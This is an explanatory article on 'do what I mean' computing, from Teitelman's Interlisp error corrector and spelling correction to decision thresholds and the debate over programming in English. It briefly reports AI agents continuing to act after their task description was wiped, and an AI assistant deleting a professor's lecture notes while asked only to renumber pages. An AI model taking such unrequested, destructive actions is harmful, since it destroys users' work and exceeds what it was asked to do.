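# "Do what I mean": computers that act on what their users intend, from Interlisp to AI assistants

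## What it takes for a machine to do what its user means

"Do what I mean", or DWIM, is the ideal that a computer should act on what its user intends, even when the input is mistyped, vague or incomplete. Warren Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates the feature that popularized the phrase to 1970, when his error corrector of that name became part of a Lisp programming system. The label now covers any system that acts on an inferred request instead of the literal one, from the phone keyboard that turns "teh" into "the" to the AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions on someone's behalf.

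Suppose a user types "delete the old drafts" into a program that manages files. The folder holds three drafts of a report, the finished report, and a draft contract that nobody has changed since spring. The user wants to delete the three report drafts because the finished version has replaced them. That result is the user's *intent*, meaning what someone wants from an input, which the input may express badly or only in part. But the program has a fixed rule that "old" means unchanged for thirty days. It follows the rule correctly and deletes the contract, which the user wanted to keep, but it leaves the third report draft because that draft dates from last week.

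*Literal interpretation* means carrying out an input exactly as fixed rules define it, or rejecting it if the rules do not cover it. Most software would have rejected this request, since it has no rule for "old". Programming and query languages are *formal languages*, in which fixed rules determine what each valid expression means. An instruction to delete every file that has "draft" in its name and was last changed before 1 November has one meaning in such a language, but the user has to work out that wording. In English, by contrast, "old" can mean aged or replaced, "drafts" can be files or unsent emails, and "delete" can mean move to the trash or erase permanently.

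Fixed rules do not protect users from their own slips either, because a slip can produce something valid. Jurafsky and Martin's *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (2026) cites estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors are valid English words, such as "minuets" for "minutes". A checker that only looks for invalid words misses all of these.

A program that guesses what its user meant can display the guess, as Teitelman's corrector did with a printed message. It can also make a *silent correction*, which replaces the user's input with the guess without notifying or asking them. The difference matters most when the guess is wrong, since a user who never saw the change has no reason to reverse it.

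### Listing, ranking, deciding

To delete the right files when a user says "delete the old drafts", a program must list the possible meanings of the request and rank them by how likely the user is to mean each. It must then decide whether to act on the most likely one, ask the user, or report an error.

Spelling correctors do all this on a small scale. *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) describes a program that took words rejected by a standard spelling checker, proposed corrections and sorted them by probability. Listing the candidates is easy here because most misspellings are one slip away from the intended word. The program can try every way of adding, dropping or changing a letter or swapping two neighbours, and keep whatever is in the dictionary. For "acress", this yields "actress", "cress", "caress", "access", "across"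 and "acres".

No dictionary of intents exists for whole sentences. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model propose a handful of possible intents in plain English, then score how well each fits the conversation so far. Like any method that chooses from a list, this one cannot recover what the user meant if the list omits it.

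The ranking rule is the same for a misspelled word and an ambiguous sentence. The probability of an intent, given the input, is proportional to the probability that someone with that intent would produce that input, times the prior probability of the intent, meaning how likely it was before the input arrived:

P(intent | input) ∝ P(input | intent) × P(intent)

This is Bayes' rule without its denominator, the overall probability of the input. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change their order.

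To apply this to the drafts with invented numbers, suppose that this user removed files by age in nine out of ten past clear-outs, and removed versions that a later one had replaced in the other. Suppose also that people who want to clear files by age say "delete the old drafts" 30% of the time (they often give a date instead), while people who want to clear replaced versions say it 60% of the time. The products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives about 82% for age and 18% for replacement. This ranking is sensible given the program's evidence, but its best guess is still wrong for the user with the contract.

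Real figures can be just as treacherous. Jurafsky and Martin work through "acress" with counts of typing slips and of word frequencies in a corpus of about 404 million words:

| Candidate | P(input given word) | P(word) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres (two possible slips) | 0.0000321 and 0.0000342 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 each |
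| access | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

Jurafsky and Martin consider how a spelling corrector should handle "acress" in a sentence describing a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" defined her. The writer meant "actress". Dropping the "t" from "actress" is about 13 times as likely a slip as typing "e" for the "o" in "across", but "across" is about 13 times as common a word, and it scores slightly higher when the two factors are combined. When Jurafsky and Martin replace the word frequencies with probabilities that account for the neighbouring words "versatile" and "whose", "actress" becomes 210 times as probable as "across", even before the likelihood of each slip is considered. The correction came from a better prior, meaning better knowledge of what people are likely to write. For a request about files, the equivalent would be knowledge of the folder,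 the user and what people generally want done with contracts.

The program must then decide whether to make the correction. A corrector that always takes the top-ranked word will overcorrect, replacing rare but correct words, especially names, with more common ones. The usual remedy, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, is to change a word only when the correction scores higher than the original by more than a set margin. Other software lets the user decide. Git, a program that developers use to track changes to code, has an autocorrect setting in *help.c* that controls what happens after a mistyped command. Git can run its best guess immediately or after a short delay, ask for confirmation first, or, by default, only show the suggestion.

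A program can be good at language and still be bad at this last job. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted AI agents partway through tasks in simulated environments, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let each agent either act or ask what it was supposed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept acting in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in a simulated shop, but only 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory. The agents could still see their earlier steps, so they could sometimes have worked out the task from those. That doesn't explain every case, because in some responses the agent said the task was missing and proceeded anyway.

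### When a guess beats an error message

How sure should a program be before it acts? Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, and compare acting with stopping at an error message. After an error the user has to state the request again. A right guess saves that effort, worth B. A wrong guess costs C, the effort of putting things back. (The user must then also restate the request, but an error message would have required that too, so it cancels out.) Acting therefore gains, on average,

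pB − (1 − p)C

and this is greater than zero exactly when

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a right guess saves 5 seconds. If the deleted files sit in a trash folder and restoring them takes 10 seconds, the threshold is 10/15, or about 67%. If the deletion is permanent and the user needs two hours to rewrite the contract, the threshold is 7,200/7,205, or about 99.93%. The program in the example gave its guess an 82% chance of being right, so it should act only if the files go to a trash folder. Acting then saves a little over 2 seconds per request on average, wrong guesses included, whereas acting when the deletion is permanent loses nearly 22 minutes on average.

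So the ability to undo matters as much as accuracy. The 67% threshold for a reversible deletion allows one wrong guess in three, while the 99.93% threshold for a permanent one allows only one in about 1,440. To make guessing worthwhile, engineers can either cut the program's error rate by a factor of about 480 or add a trash folder so that users can recover deleted files.

The same rule applies to doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. This equals H/(B + H), the same expression. For software, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz derived the threshold in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, from the values of the four outcomes given by whether the program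 acts and whether the user wanted the action. Adding the option of asking the user gives two thresholds instead of one. Horvitz also pointed out that the values of the outcomes depend on circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold, while a user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it.

C can be larger than it looks for two reasons. First, it is an average over all wrong guesses, so a rare disaster can dominate it. If 99 wrong guesses in 100 take 10 seconds to repair and the hundredth takes two hours, the average is about 82 seconds and the threshold rises from 67% to 94%. Second, an undo helps only if it still works when the user finds the mistake. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while it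 was supposed to be renumbering pages. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Hardly any reading of "renumber the pages" includes deleting them, so Claude probably did not delete them because it ranked the possible readings wrongly, but the backup limited the damage whatever the cause.

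When mistakes are easy to fix, a program also has less reason to ask its user questions first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on ambiguous factual questions, including a version where a simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. In that version, by the method's estimate, asking first often had no benefit over answering and waiting for the correction. This result would not carry over to the contract, where a mistake is harder to take back than a wrong answer in a conversation.

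### People's time against predictability

The case for letting a computer guess what its user means starts from Teitelman's belief that people's time is worth more than the computer's. He traced this belief to a 1960 error message about the word DIMENSION, which was misspelled on line 70 of a Fortran program. He thought that if the computer could tell which word the programmer had meant, it should have accepted the word and carried on. He compared the machine to a parent sending a child upstairs for making a mistake.

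Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory made the argument more broadly in a debate published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Computers had more and more untrained users, the information on them kept changing, and people had more to keep track of than they could handle. Maes argued that an overloaded person has to delegate at some point, and that a better interface would not remove that need. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing its engine, Maes would leave the details to a mechanic as long as the job came out more or less right.

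Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, on the other side of the debate, wanted tools whose behaviour users could predict. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he argued that when a system makes a surprising change, users must stop to see what happened, and may then worry that they cannot foresee the next change or reverse this one. Asking permission first helps, but it interrupts them. Shneiderman was also concerned about responsibility. People who direct each step can answer for the result and take some pride in it, but he thought the promoters of agents usually avoided the question of who answers for a failure. Peters (2004) gives similar advice for programming languages in *The Zen of Python*, a list of design principles for Python: "In the face of ambiguity, refuse the temptation to guess."

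The threshold rule can account for part of Shneiderman's objection. If users cannot trust the program and spend v seconds checking every guess, right or wrong, the threshold becomes (C + v)/(B + C). With B at 5 seconds and C at 10, two seconds of checking raise it from 67% to 80%, and five seconds raise it to 100%, at which point even perfect guesses save no time. An unpredictable helper can therefore waste people's time by Teitelman's own measure. Responsibility is harder to express in seconds, and the disagreement about it is over what people should want from a tool.

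The two sides were closer than the debate's title suggests. Maes agreed that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as when a computer decides where on a disk to store a file, provided that the user can still predict what will happen. Maes thought they were mostly looking at different problems, since Shneiderman focused on trained professionals with orderly data and she focused on casual users of the chaotic early web. Both camps also valued being able to undo actions. Shneiderman's preferred interfaces relied on actions that users could quickly reverse, and the Lisp system that gained DWIM in 1970 gained an undo command the same year.

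The history of the ideal runs from 1966, when Teitelman finished his doctoral thesis at MIT on a system that helped programmers change their programs, to the AI agents of 2026. Database interfaces, expert systems, programming by example and web search came in between. The dispute over whether people should program computers in ordinary English goes back to the 1950s.

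## Interlisp's error corrector and the programmers who disliked it, 1966 to 1983

Teitelman's doctoral project at MIT was PILOT, a layer of software between a programmer and the program being written. He wrote it in Lisp, a language in which programs are lists like any other data, so one program can read and rewrite another. PILOT's users could attach "advice" to part of a program, which was extra code that ran before or after that part, without editing the part itself. They could also type requests in a loose mixture of Lisp and English. In *PILOT*, Teitelman (1966) summed up the philosophy as "let the computer do it".

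Typing slips were still the user's problem. In one of the thesis's examples the user types IFF for IF, and PILOT fails to recognize the condition. In another, PILOT stopped at a function that Teitelman had not yet defined, and he had to put the parentheses in by hand. (He got that wrong the first time too.)

After his doctorate, Teitelman joined Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and built programming tools for its version of Lisp. BBN Lisp became Interlisp after he moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1972. He still resented a Fortran compiler that had identified a misspelled word in 1960 but stopped compiling, though he didn't act on the problem until he used a faulty teletype. According to his 2008 history, its sticking keys doubled letters one night, and Lisp kept rejecting the names he typed. He realized that any competent Lisp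 programmer would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. He held DWIM to the same standard, so it needed information about Lisp and common typing errors, but not about the purpose of anyone's program.

Sources disagree about when Teitelman introduced DWIM. His 2008 history dates it to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* says he introduced it in 1968 on an earlier computer, the SDS 940. In *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant*, Teitelman (1977) recalled starting work on a primitive spelling corrector in 1969. A common account places DWIM even earlier, as part of PILOT, before 1966.

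These dates probably refer to different stages of the work. The earliest fits PILOT and its philosophy better than it fits an error corrector, given what happened to IFF. By 1969 PILOT was running inside BBN Lisp, and *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman, 1969) described it taking corrective action after errors, based on the user's earlier instructions. The 1983 manual cites that paper for DWIM, so 1968 may be the date of this error handling, and the spelling corrector may have followed a year later. In 1970 BBN moved its Lisp to a larger computer, and according to the *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1974), the extra memory made "a more sophisticated DWIM" practical. The later DWIM also relied on a way of resuming interrupted computations that Teitelman's history dates to 1970.

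Teitelman had discussed the spelling corrector with a colleague for months before he installed it. Soon afterwards, the colleague rushed into his office to report that the system had corrected an error. Teitelman was surprised at the excitement, since the colleague already knew what the corrector was meant to do. "Yes, but it *really did it!*" the colleague replied.

### From an error to a repaired program

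A Lisp expression is a list in parentheses. Its first item names a function and the other items are the function's inputs, so (ITIMES 3 2) multiplies 3 by 2. The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual describes a version of DWIM that dealt with two kinds of error: a first item that named no known function, and a name elsewhere that had no value.

When Lisp's interpreter, the program that runs Lisp code, encountered one of these errors, it called FAULTEVAL or, in some cases, a related function. Without DWIM, FAULTEVAL raised an error, which usually paused the program so the programmer could inspect it. Turning DWIM on replaced FAULTEVAL with a version that tried to fix the expression first.

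This version tried possible fixes in a set order. For a name without a value, it first checked for a stray quotation mark and for the looser syntax called CLISP. Next it looked for a 9 or a 0 inside the name, because on many keyboards a typist who misses the shift key gets one of these instead of a parenthesis. It then checked for a 7 typed in place of a quotation mark, applied any rules the user had added, and finally tried spelling correction. If nothing worked, the user got the ordinary error. Leaving spelling until last makes sense, since a 9 in the middle of an unknown name points to one particular slip, while most unknown names look a little like some other name.

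Mistyped parentheses were the worst errors to repair by hand. If someone typed `9CAR` for `(CAR`, Lisp read it as an unknown name and grouped everything after it wrongly. The programmer had to delete the 9 and rearrange the nested lists. DWIM made both repairs by calling Lisp's own editor.

To correct a misspelling, DWIM compared the unknown name with a list chosen by where the error occurred. If the name stood for a variable inside a function, DWIM searched that function's variables first, then a general list of variables. It used separate lists for unknown functions. Interlisp added names to the general lists as the user worked and dropped the oldest once the temporary part of a list grew past 30 names (60 for one list). A name used to correct a misspelling normally became permanent. The lists served as a crude Bayesian prior, since DWIM would consider a function the user had edited that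 morning but not an obscure one that nobody had touched.

DWIM measured how close two words were by counting their disagreements, dividing by the length of the longer word, and subtracting the result from one. CONX and CONS disagree in one letter of four, so they score 75%, just above the usual minimum of 70%. PRTTYPRNT lacks two of the eleven letters of PRETTYPRINT and scores 82%. CS also lacks two letters of CONS, but it scores only 50% because CONS is shorter. DWIM ignored doubled letters, which a teletype's sticking keys could produce, so CONNSSS matched CONS perfectly. When two candidates tied, as CONS and COND did for CONZ, DWIM left the word unchanged.

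### Five mistakes in a factorial

The manual demonstrates all this on a function for factorials. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. A program can compute it by returning 1 if N is zero and otherwise multiplying N by the factorial of N − 1. The user types:

```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND
  ((ZEROP N0 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 9SUB1 N]
```

The square bracket at the end closes every open parenthesis. COND introduces clauses, each with a condition and a result, and T, Lisp's word for "true", marks the clause to use when no earlier condition holds. Lisp accepts this definition because it looks up the names only when the function runs. The user then types FACT(3).

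The first error comes at N0, which has no value. DWIM reads the 0 as a right parenthesis, which closes the test for zero and makes 1 its result. Next, an extra parenthesis in front of T causes Lisp to treat T as a function, and DWIM removes the extra pair. ITIMS is one letter short of ITIMES, an agreement of 83%, and FACCT is FACT with a doubled letter, which counts as a perfect match. Last comes 9SUB1, which DWIM changes to (SUB1, the function that subtracts one. The computation then runs to the end and prints 6. The definition now reads:

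```
(FACT
  [LAMBDA (N)
    (COND
      ((ZEROP N) 1)
      (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N])
```

The function runs four times to get from 3 down to 0, but each error occurred only once because DWIM supplied the value of the corrected expression and also changed the expression in the program, so later runs used the repaired definition. When a program constructed the faulty expression as it ran, there was no source to repair, and DWIM had to correct the same misspelling every time.

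Continuing after a repair was sometimes harder than making it. If the T clause had ended up inside the clause before it, Lisp would already have run the expression that gave the right result and discarded its value. DWIM would then have to run that expression again, which could be a mistake if it printed a cheque. So DWIM asked permission unless every function in the expression was on a list of functions that were safe to repeat. The manual's example of a safe expression sets X to a list built from other values, and doing that twice has the same effect as doing it once. But the test was only approximate, because the list included the functions for assignment and addition. An expression that added 1 to X would also pass, even though running it twice adds 2.

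### Asking first, and taking silence for yes

DWIM had two modes. In TRUSTING mode it made most corrections and printed a message about each one. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it asked before it changed a program. The manual runs the factorial in both:

| Slip | Correction | TRUSTING mode | CAUTIOUS mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | N ) | Asks, user agrees | Asks, user agrees |
| Extra parentheses around the T clause | Removes them | Corrects and prints a message | Asks, user agrees |
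| ITIMS | ITIMES | Corrects and prints a message | Asks, gets no reply, corrects |
| FACCT | FACT | Corrects and prints a message | Asks, gets no reply, corrects |
| 9SUB1 | ( SUB1 | Asks, user agrees | Asks, user refuses, program pauses |

Both modes had exceptions. DWIM always asked about a 9 or a 0, even in TRUSTING mode, and CAUTIOUS mode did not make it ask about the spelling of a command that the user had just typed. When it did ask, it waited a set number of seconds (three times as long for parentheses) and then, by default, answered "yes" for the user. Users who wanted time to think had to press the space bar.

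Teitelman describes this as a convenience in his history. Users would start a long computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished with several corrections made. He recalled that the automatic answer could also be "no", depending on how close the match was. In 1981, he and his PARC colleague Larry Masinter argued that using Interlisp should feel like a conversation, in which the system does not interrupt people to correct obvious mistakes.

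A few corrections were silent. DWIM expanded certain abbreviations without a word, presumably because their users had typed them on purpose.

Users could reverse DWIM's bad corrections with UNDO. Interlisp kept a history of what the user had typed, along with any DWIM messages and the information needed to reverse each operation. Someone who noticed a bad correction four edits later could undo it without undoing the later edits. Teitelman pointed out in 2008 that editors still could not do this.

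### From fixing errors to accepting looser syntax

Teitelman saw that when Lisp could not evaluate an expression, FAULTEVAL could be used either to correct a mistake or to support syntax that programmers wanted. In 1971 he added CLISP, short for Conversational Lisp, which let people write arithmetic in the usual order and use fewer parentheses. A programmer could type IF X IS LESS THAN Y AND Z IS NULL, followed by THEN and ELSE. The first time Lisp tried to evaluate such an expression, it called FAULTEVAL, and DWIM translated the expression into ordinary Lisp.

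In this way (X + Y) became (PLUS X Y). Lisp expects a function in first position, and X was not one, so the expression caused an error that triggered the translation. If the programmer had also defined a function called X, there would have been no error, and Lisp would have tried to run that function. The meaning of (X + Y) therefore depended on what else was in the program. Instead of waiting for such errors, users could run DWIMIFY, a command that made the corrections and translations throughout a program in advance. For DWIMIFY, the automatic answer to a spelling question changed from "yes" to "no".

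Teitelman (1973) stressed in *CLISP* that users could mix Lisp and CLISP without keeping track of which was which. In 2008 he counted CLISP among his less successful features, "although loved by some". CLISP was still a formal language whose English words had fixed translations, and in that respect it differed only a little from PILOT.

### Did a wrong correction do any harm?

According to the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, and "no harm is done" when it did, because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. After a wrong guess, the user could interrupt the program, reverse the change with UNDO, and make the right correction by hand. The one exception, according to the manual, would be a wrong correction that started a destructive computation and lost information before the user could interrupt it, but this had not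 yet happened.

This amounts to saying that the harm from a wrong guess, C in the threshold rule, is close to zero, so almost any guess is worth making. But that holds only if the user notices the wrong guess. The colleague who went for coffee returned to a finished computation and a few printed messages. If one of the corrections had substituted the wrong variable, the answer might still have looked plausible.

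The best-known story about DWIM is an instance of the manual's exception. It appears in the *DWIM* entry of FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, which took the entry from the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and lore. According to the entry, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, where the editor marked backup files with a $ at the end of their names. A programmer who needed disk space typed "delete *$" to delete all the backup files, but there weren't any. The interpreter reported that it had found no match, treated the command as "delete *", and began to delete everything on the disk. The programmer stopped it after about half a dozen files, and later admitted being tempted to tie Teitelman to a chair and type the command twice on Teitelman's machine.

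This story is folklore, and the entry gives no date and doesn't name the victim. By the manual's measure, "*$" and "*" are only in 50% agreement, well below the usual minimum of 70%. Either the command interpreter used a looser rule than Interlisp did or the story was embellished. Either way, it doesn't necessarily contradict the manual, because the manual is about errors in Lisp programs.

True or not, the story shows a flaw in the manual's reasoning. The programmer's command, "Delete *$", was correct but had nothing to delete, and without DWIM nobody would have needed to step in. A corrector that treats an unusual result as an error can turn a harmless request into a destructive one, which is worse than showing an error message.

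### Whose typing did it fit?

The other standing complaint was that DWIM suited only Teitelman's typing. According to FOLDOC, he wrote it to fix his own typos, and it often miscorrected those of people whose style differed from his. Some of these users said DWIM stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine", and others said it stood for "Do What Teitelman Means".

This is partly true. DWIM did not penalize doubled letters because Teitelman's own teletype was broken. But Interlisp also had a setting for fast typists, who swap letters more often. Turning it on raised the agreement between IPULX and IPLUS from 60%, which was too low for DWIM to correct the word, to 80%, which was high enough. Users could also tell DWIM where the parentheses were on their keyboards. Evidently Teitelman knew that people type differently, though users had to find these settings to benefit from them.

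In *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces*, Durham, Lamb and Saxe (1982) measured how much a general-purpose corrector could do for a whole community by adding one to RdMail, an email program that several hundred researchers used at Carnegie-Mellon University. Their corrector was much simpler than DWIM. It looked for commands that differed from what the user had typed by one added, missing or changed letter, or by a swap of two adjacent letters. During the experiment it asked for confirmation every time.

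Over 41 days users entered 455,811 keywords, and RdMail failed to identify 2,527 of them, about one in 180. The new mechanism resolved 27% of these failures, 16% as typing slips and 11% as abbreviations that matched several commands, from which the user picked one. This took about half a second of computer time a day.

The four slips accounted for 83% of the typing errors in words of three letters or more. That counts somewhat against the idea that a corrector must fit one person's hands, since a short list of slips covered most of what several hundred people got wrong. (The study did not test DWIM, and to protect privacy the researchers recorded nothing that would have let them compare one typist with another.)

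When the program offered one or more spelling corrections, users accepted one only 66% of the time. Some refusals were accidents, and some users were playing with the corrector (one apparently typed 28 different misspellings of "Put" in a row). The program's method was also cruder than DWIM's, so its suggestions would be worse. Still, a refusal rate of a third weakens the case for DWIM. It is far from "almost never" wrong, and it suggests that a corrector of this kind should ask before changing anything that matters.

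The second result concerns the remaining errors. About 20% of all the failures were probably mistakes of grammar or vocabulary, where the user had forgotten a command's name or left a word out. Durham and colleagues give the example of someone who files a message under "ICs", for integrated circuits, when the category is called "chips". A program could not match the two by comparing letters and would need information about their meanings. The best the researchers could suggest was to show the user a list of all the categories.

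They also invented an example to show the harm a wrong correction could do. A user types "overwite" and the program takes it for "Overwrite", which permanently removes deleted messages. The user had meant to type "dover wite", which sends a file called WITE to a printer called Dover. Asking first does not help much if pressing return means "yes", because people press return out of habit. Their compromise was to correct without asking when the user could undo the result, and otherwise to ask, with "no" as the safer default. DWIM, by contrast, assumed "yes" after a delay. Some RdMail users kept asking for a way to turn the warnings off, and the program's maintainers gave them one.

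### Languages that guess and languages that refuse

Before Teitelman, Cornell University had built the kind of error correction he had wanted from the Fortran compiler. Its teaching language CORC tried to repair students' mistakes as early as 1962. CORC's best-known successor was PL/C, which Cornell released in 1970 and more than 250 universities eventually used. The PL/C compiler never rejected a program. Given PUT LIST (A B), it inserted the missing comma and semicolon, reported both changes, and carried on. If it could not repair a statement, it replaced it with one that printed an error message. It also kept programs running after mistakes such as division by zero.

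PL/C could not prompt users about their errors, because users submitted programs on punched cards and might wait hours for the output. This made guessing more attractive, since a right repair saved half a day and a wrong one wasted a run that would have failed anyway. A contributor to a Unix history mailing list, TUHS (2024), recalled that right guesses meant fewer trips to the card reader. But one wrong repair could produce a string of further errors unrelated to the student's mistake, and PL/C's designers worked hard to prevent this.

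Once people had terminals and could rerun a program in seconds, this argument became much weaker. The remaining disagreement was a matter of taste, and it also divided the designers of network protocols and web browsers. Perl, which Larry Wall released in 1987, guesses what the programmer meant. If a Perl program adds 2 to the text "3 apples", the result is 5. Python raises an error for the same addition, in keeping with Tim Peters's advice to refuse the temptation to guess. Perl's choice is convenient in a ten-line script, but in a large program it can bring back the coffee-break problem, because a bad value can pass through much of the program before anybody notices.

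Emacs, a text editor that its users extend in Lisp, adopted both the idea and the name DWIM. Its command comment-dwim turns the selected lines of a program into comments, which the computer ignores, or turns them back into code if they are already comments. An add-on called Magit has magit-diff-dwim, which shows the recent changes to whatever the cursor is on. Both commands use context to choose among several things the user might want, rather than to correct mistakes, and the user sees the result at once. Programmers who would never let a compiler rewrite their code can use these commands routinely, since a wrong guess takes a keystroke or two to fix.

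Python has since moved slightly closer to Teitelman's approach. Version 3.10, released in 2021, began comparing an unknown name with the names already defined and printing "Did you mean" with the closest match. Python still stops at the error, as the Fortran compiler did in 1960.

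## The argument over programming in ordinary English, 1959 to 1983

DWIM corrected mistakes in Lisp, but its users still had to write Lisp. The first big effort to bring programs closer to English came a decade earlier. In May 1959 the US Department of Defense gathered about forty people from computer manufacturers, government and other organizations at the Pentagon to discuss a common language for business data processing. Their project became COBOL, the Common Business Oriented Language. Jean Sammet, who represented the manufacturer Sylvania, helped write the specification. Sammet (1969) recalls in *Programming Languages* that COBOL's designers wanted the language to be natural, by which they meant English-like.

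The committee borrowed heavily from FLOW-MATIC, an earlier language from the manufacturer Remington Rand. A FLOW-MATIC program might compare two product numbers and continue with IF GREATER GO TO OPERATION 10. Remington Rand's people believed that everyone in business would rather spell out a calculation one statement at a time than write a formula. Others on the committee disagreed, and some of them were still arguing when Sammet wrote her book. She thought the choice between "equals" and "=" was a question for a psychologist.

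COBOL was still a formal language, whose compiler accepted only certain English words in certain arrangements. Some of them were "noise words" that only made a statement easier to read. A word that was necessary in one part of a program could be noise in another, so programmers could not rely on their knowledge of English to write COBOL. John McCarthy, who had designed Lisp, compared the result to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs" in *Programming a computer in English* (1990).

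COBOL achieved its main aim of running on different manufacturers' machines. In December 1960, Remington Rand and RCA exchanged programs and ran them on both companies' computers with few changes. COBOL's English wording was meant for inexperienced programmers and for people, including managers, who had to read programs they had not written. Professional programmers disliked how much they had to write. A British system called Rapidwrite let them write in shorthand, which it expanded into full COBOL. HOPL's *COBOL*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, calls the jokes about COBOL's wordiness misguided, because the language's designers replaced only a few symbols with words and other languages already used English for the rest.

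English wording may help readers of a program less than it seems to. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, criticized MIRFAC, a 1963 compiler for mathematical notation and plain English, for this reason. He argued that someone who understands the problem being solved but not programming will see familiar words, recognize the problem, and probably approve the program even if it is wrong. A manager who can read every word of a COBOL program may miss its errors in the same way.

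### Sammet's case for English

Sammet argued for going much further than COBOL in *The use of English as a programming language* (1966), a talk she called a "personal plea". She gives the argument at length in her book. She used "English" to mean whatever language the user already worked in, including mathematical notation and chemical diagrams.

Sammet argued that there were too few programmers to keep computers busy, since engineers produced a new generation of machines roughly every five years. She thought better tools for professionals would not be enough, and that physicists and insurance brokers should be able to program computers themselves, just as most people drive their own cars. She compared the shortage to the one the telephone company would have faced if it had not let callers dial for themselves, when it would supposedly have needed every woman between 20 and 50 as an operator.

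She proposed that the computer ask the user what an ambiguous request meant. It would also ask about unfamiliar terms, and object to requests that conflicted with earlier ones or took too much of the machine's time. Asking is less demanding than guessing correctly every time, but the computer would first have to detect that a request had more than one meaning.

Others objected that English would encourage sloppy thinking. Sammet replied that she had never seen a programming language make anyone rigorous. People left necessary steps out of Fortran programs too, and she thought they were more likely to do so because the notation distracted them from the problem. She also argued that users did not need to understand the machine, since hardly anyone understood a television or even a toaster. She conceded that the technology for programming in English did not exist and would be too expensive,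 but thought such problems had never stopped the computer industry before.

Sammet also distinguished programs from the questions people were starting to ask databases in English. A request for evening trains with dining cars takes one sentence, but a program might need hundreds. One of her examples, a problem from an IBM Fortran manual, is to calculate the average salary in each five-year age group of a village, given a card for each person with their age and 1960 income. The problem statement includes a warning not to divide by zero if an age group is empty.

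Even this careful wording has gaps. It doesn't specify what to print for an empty group. The groups stop at 95–99, so a villager aged 100 belongs to none of them. The request is for salaries, but the cards record income, which may include rent or a pension. A programmer using any language would have to settle these points or overlook them.

### Averaging the positive numbers

A much shorter instruction has the same problem. Suppose someone asks for the average of the positive numbers in the list 4, 0, −3, 8, 8.

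| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all entries above zero | 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.67 |
| Mean, with zero counted as positive | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |
| Mean, with repeated numbers counted once | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 |
| Median, the middle value, of entries above zero | 8 |

Most people would choose the first reading, and so would a program with a sensible prior. But a real list might contain "n/a" or "about 12", and the user may want to skip such entries, convert them or be told about them. If the list has no positive numbers, there is nothing to average, and the result could be zero, a blank or an error message.

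In Python, the first reading looks like this:

```
total = 0
count = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x > 0:
        total = total + x
        count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

The programmer has to type either `>` or `>=`, which settles whether zero is included, even if the programmer never thought about it. Adding up the entries and dividing by their number settles the other two choices in the table. But the programmer can write all seven lines without considering a list with no positive numbers, and on such a list the program stops with a division-by-zero error. Formal notation forces the programmer to make some decisions and leaves others to be discovered when the program fails, so this example gives some support to both Sammet and her opponents.

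In 1972, I. D. Hill argued against programming in English, using everyday instructions that fail when someone follows them exactly. Miller's *Natural language programming* (1981) gives a similar example from shampoo labels, which tell people to wet their hair, apply shampoo, rinse and repeat. Someone who followed them literally would never stop. Such instructions depend on the reader's common sense, so these examples count against English as a programming language only as long as computers lack common sense.

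### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

Dijkstra's best-known objection does not depend on the limitations of computers. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979, also known as EWD667) begins by discussing people who blamed the machine for obeying instructions that contained an obvious mistake. Teitelman had blamed his Fortran compiler for rejecting such a mistake, but Dijkstra considered it progress that newer languages responded to many silly mistakes with an error message, where older ones had produced a wrong result.

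Supporters of programming in English assumed that if the machine did more of the work, people would do less. Dijkstra denied that there was a fixed amount of work to divide, because communicating takes work too. A badly chosen way of communicating can create more work for both the person and the machine.

He then argued from the history of mathematics that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that algebra in the Islamic world died out when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. In his account, progress resumed in Europe with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. This history is far too simple. Euclid proved in words that there is no largest prime number, and many things besides notation affect whether mathematics flourishes.

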